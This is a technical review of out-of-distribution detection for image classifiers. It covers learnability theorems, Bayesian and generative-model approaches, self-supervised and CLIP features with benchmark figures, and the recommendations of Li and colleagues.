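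The condition fails when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs from 1 to 3. Accepting everything gives an ID error of zero, and rejecting everything gives an OOD error of zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But any rule must accept or reject each input between 1 and 2, so if half of all inputs are OOD (α = 0.5), the lowest possible error is 25%. The best rule also depends on α, because accepting the overlap is better when OOD inputs are rare and rejecting it is better when they are common. ID training data contain no information about α, so no method can learn which rule to use.

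A similar result holds for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a family of scores contains two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no method can learn the best ranking for every possible pair of distributions. The best order for those two inputs may depend on the OOD distribution.

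Ruling out overlap is not enough either. The 2022 paper proves that the task remains unlearnable under three further conditions:

- For every input, the family contains at least one rule that rejects it.
- The rules can accept an unlimited number of different inputs.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many points its rules can divide in every possible way.

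Ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions when inputs can take infinitely many values. For fully connected networks, when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, the task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this requirement, but the number of possible images is so large (about 7,400 digits long for CIFAR-sized images) that the guarantee has little practical value.

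The results are more favourable when the set of possible OOD distributions is smaller. If the input space is bounded and the number of possible ID distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when each ID distribution has a rule that is nearly optimal both on its own data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from the ID data in both content and style, but that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

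*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is possible if every OOD input is more than a distance τ from all possible ID inputs. A detector can then accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and reject it otherwise. It never accepts an OOD input, and its error on ID inputs shrinks as the training examples fill the ID region. If the size of that region has a known limit, so does the number of examples the detector needs. Detection is also possible without a minimum distance if the ID and OOD distributions have smooth densities and do not overlap.

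This rule is close to the nearest-neighbour detector, which may explain why such detectors can work well on benchmarks despite the negative theorems. The classifier matters because the detector measures distances between features, not between images, and training can bring together the features of classes that the network did not have to separate. But the negative theorems apply to any method that learns from ID data alone, so they are not evidence against classifiers in particular.

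### Bayesian uncertainty and generative models

Li and colleagues extend their criticism to methods that represent uncertainty about the network itself. An ensemble of networks is a common example. The entropy of its average prediction has two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of each network's prediction + disagreement between the networks.

If two networks give a pair of classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty is 0.69, of which 0.37 comes from disagreement between the networks. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.69, but none of it comes from disagreement. The disagreement part, called epistemic uncertainty, reflects a lack of data, so it should be low for an ambiguous but familiar image. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) would wrongly flag such an image as out-of-distribution.

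The objection is that this uncertainty still concerns the label and shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited data it would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues showed this effect with a linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which used fixed features and a probability distribution over its weights. As the training set grew, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

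The demonstration relies on a linear layer, whose weights apply everywhere in feature space, so the ID data also determine its predictions for distant inputs. More flexible networks can make the same predictions on all the ID data but different ones elsewhere, so their disagreement may not vanish. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from uncertainty estimates that use a single set of features, and suggest ensembles whose members learn different features.

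A generative model estimates p(x), the density of the ID data, which may seem closer to the right question. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

odds that x is OOD = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [share of OOD inputs / share of ID inputs].

The model supplies only p(x | ID), and this density depends on how the data are recorded. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If we record x² instead, values near 0 have a much higher density than values near 1, although the inputs are the same. The ratio of p(x | ID) to p(x | OOD) in Bayes' rule does not change, because recording x² multiplies both densities by the same factor.

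The level of detail a model captures also matters. Suppose the ID data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model that captures individual breeds would assign each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed, which doesn't help detect cars.

Some researchers test whether an input is typical instead of whether it has a high density. In a Gaussian with 10,000 independent dimensions of variance 1, the origin has the highest density, but almost every sample has a length close to 100, so the origin's length is atypical. The average of the entries, however, is close to zero for almost every sample, so the origin is typical by that measure. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure.

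In experiments with generative models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, models that fitted the faces better were, beyond a certain point, worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct textures from noisy versions, although it had never been trained on them.

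In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute such failures to inaccurate models rather than to the use of density. The two explanations apply to different cases. If ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, the true ID density of every OOD input is zero, so a perfect model would detect them all. Inaccuracy is therefore the more plausible explanation for failures with faces and CIFAR-10 images, which hardly overlap. If the distributions overlap, even the true density may not give the best ranking, as in the earlier example of two Gaussians.

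Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends likelihood ratios as a principled method. A ratio does not depend on how the data are recorded, but it needs a second distribution to stand in for the unknown inputs, and the result can be only as good as that substitute. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for instance, uses a Gaussian fitted to all the training features as this substitute.

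### Features learned without the known classes

Another option is to use features that do not depend on the operator's classes. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. Li and colleagues tested several such networks with ImageNet-1K as ID. These are some of the FPR95 figures:

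| Network | Training | ImageNet-OOD: MSP | ImageNet-OOD: MaxLogit | Textures: MSP | Textures: MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 80.4% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 62.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Class labels | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | DINO | 76.1% | 79.0% | 61.2% | 40.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
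| ViT-G/14 | DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Training without labels made detection slightly worse with ResNet-50 and better with ViT-S/16, so it is not an advantage in itself. The DINOv2 network did best throughout. The CLIP network came next, except on Textures with MaxLogit, where the ViT-S/16 trained with DINO did better. The DINOv2 and CLIP networks are also larger than the others and learned from far more images. MSP and MaxLogit are familiar scores that need an output for each ImageNet class, so this comparison tests new features but not detection without any reference to classes.

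Distance scores don't need such outputs. Yang and colleagues argue that, on single-domain datasets, training on class labels suppresses the directions in feature space that reveal a change of domain, so they use DINOv2 as a teacher to restore them. General features can keep these directions, but a distance that weights all directions equally doesn't reflect which distinctions the operator cares about.

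With CLIP, an operator can name the classes after training. A softmax then turns the image's similarity to each name into a probability. Suppose the names are "cat", "truck" and "aeroplane", and a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.17. CLIP normally multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, so "cat" gets a probability of 99.7%. CLIP's features may represent dogs well, but the softmax only compares the three names.

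If the operator adds the name "dog" and its similarity to the image is 0.30, "dog" gets 99.8% of the probability and the three known classes share the rest. This in effect adds a class for unknown inputs without collecting images of them. But the operator has to guess what the unknown inputs will be, and a list of names cannot cover everything.

Pretraining on large collections also makes it less clear which classes are "unknown" to a network. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for some that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its classes. These networks had already learned from labelled examples of the supposedly new classes. Such pretraining can help an operator whose unknown inputs are common objects, but the higher AUROC is weak evidence of how well the networks detect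 objects that the pretraining data lacked.

### What Li and colleagues recommend

Li and colleagues advise operators to decide first whether a system should detect a shift or keep working despite it. They consider pretraining on many classes helpful but insufficient. They recommend caution with Bayesian methods when in-distribution data are plentiful. They recommend adding a class for unknown inputs only when its training examples represent the unknown inputs the system will later receive. For future research, they call for methods designed to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

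The first of these choices affects how serious their objection is. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection ill-defined because some researchers want to find new classes and others want to find inputs on which the classifier will fail. Uncertainty about the label is a poor measure of whether a class is new, but a more natural measure of whether the classifier will fail, so an ambiguous ID image may deserve a flag when the goal is to find failures.

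The new methods they call for would still face theoretical limits. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that without some assumption about which OOD distributions matter, no method can guarantee better results than guessing. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, since the probability that an input is OOD depends on p(x | OOD). Any method that estimates this probability, even one that replaces the classifier with another model, therefore needs information about the unknown inputs, such as examples, class names, a minimum distance from the ID data or a stand-in distribution.
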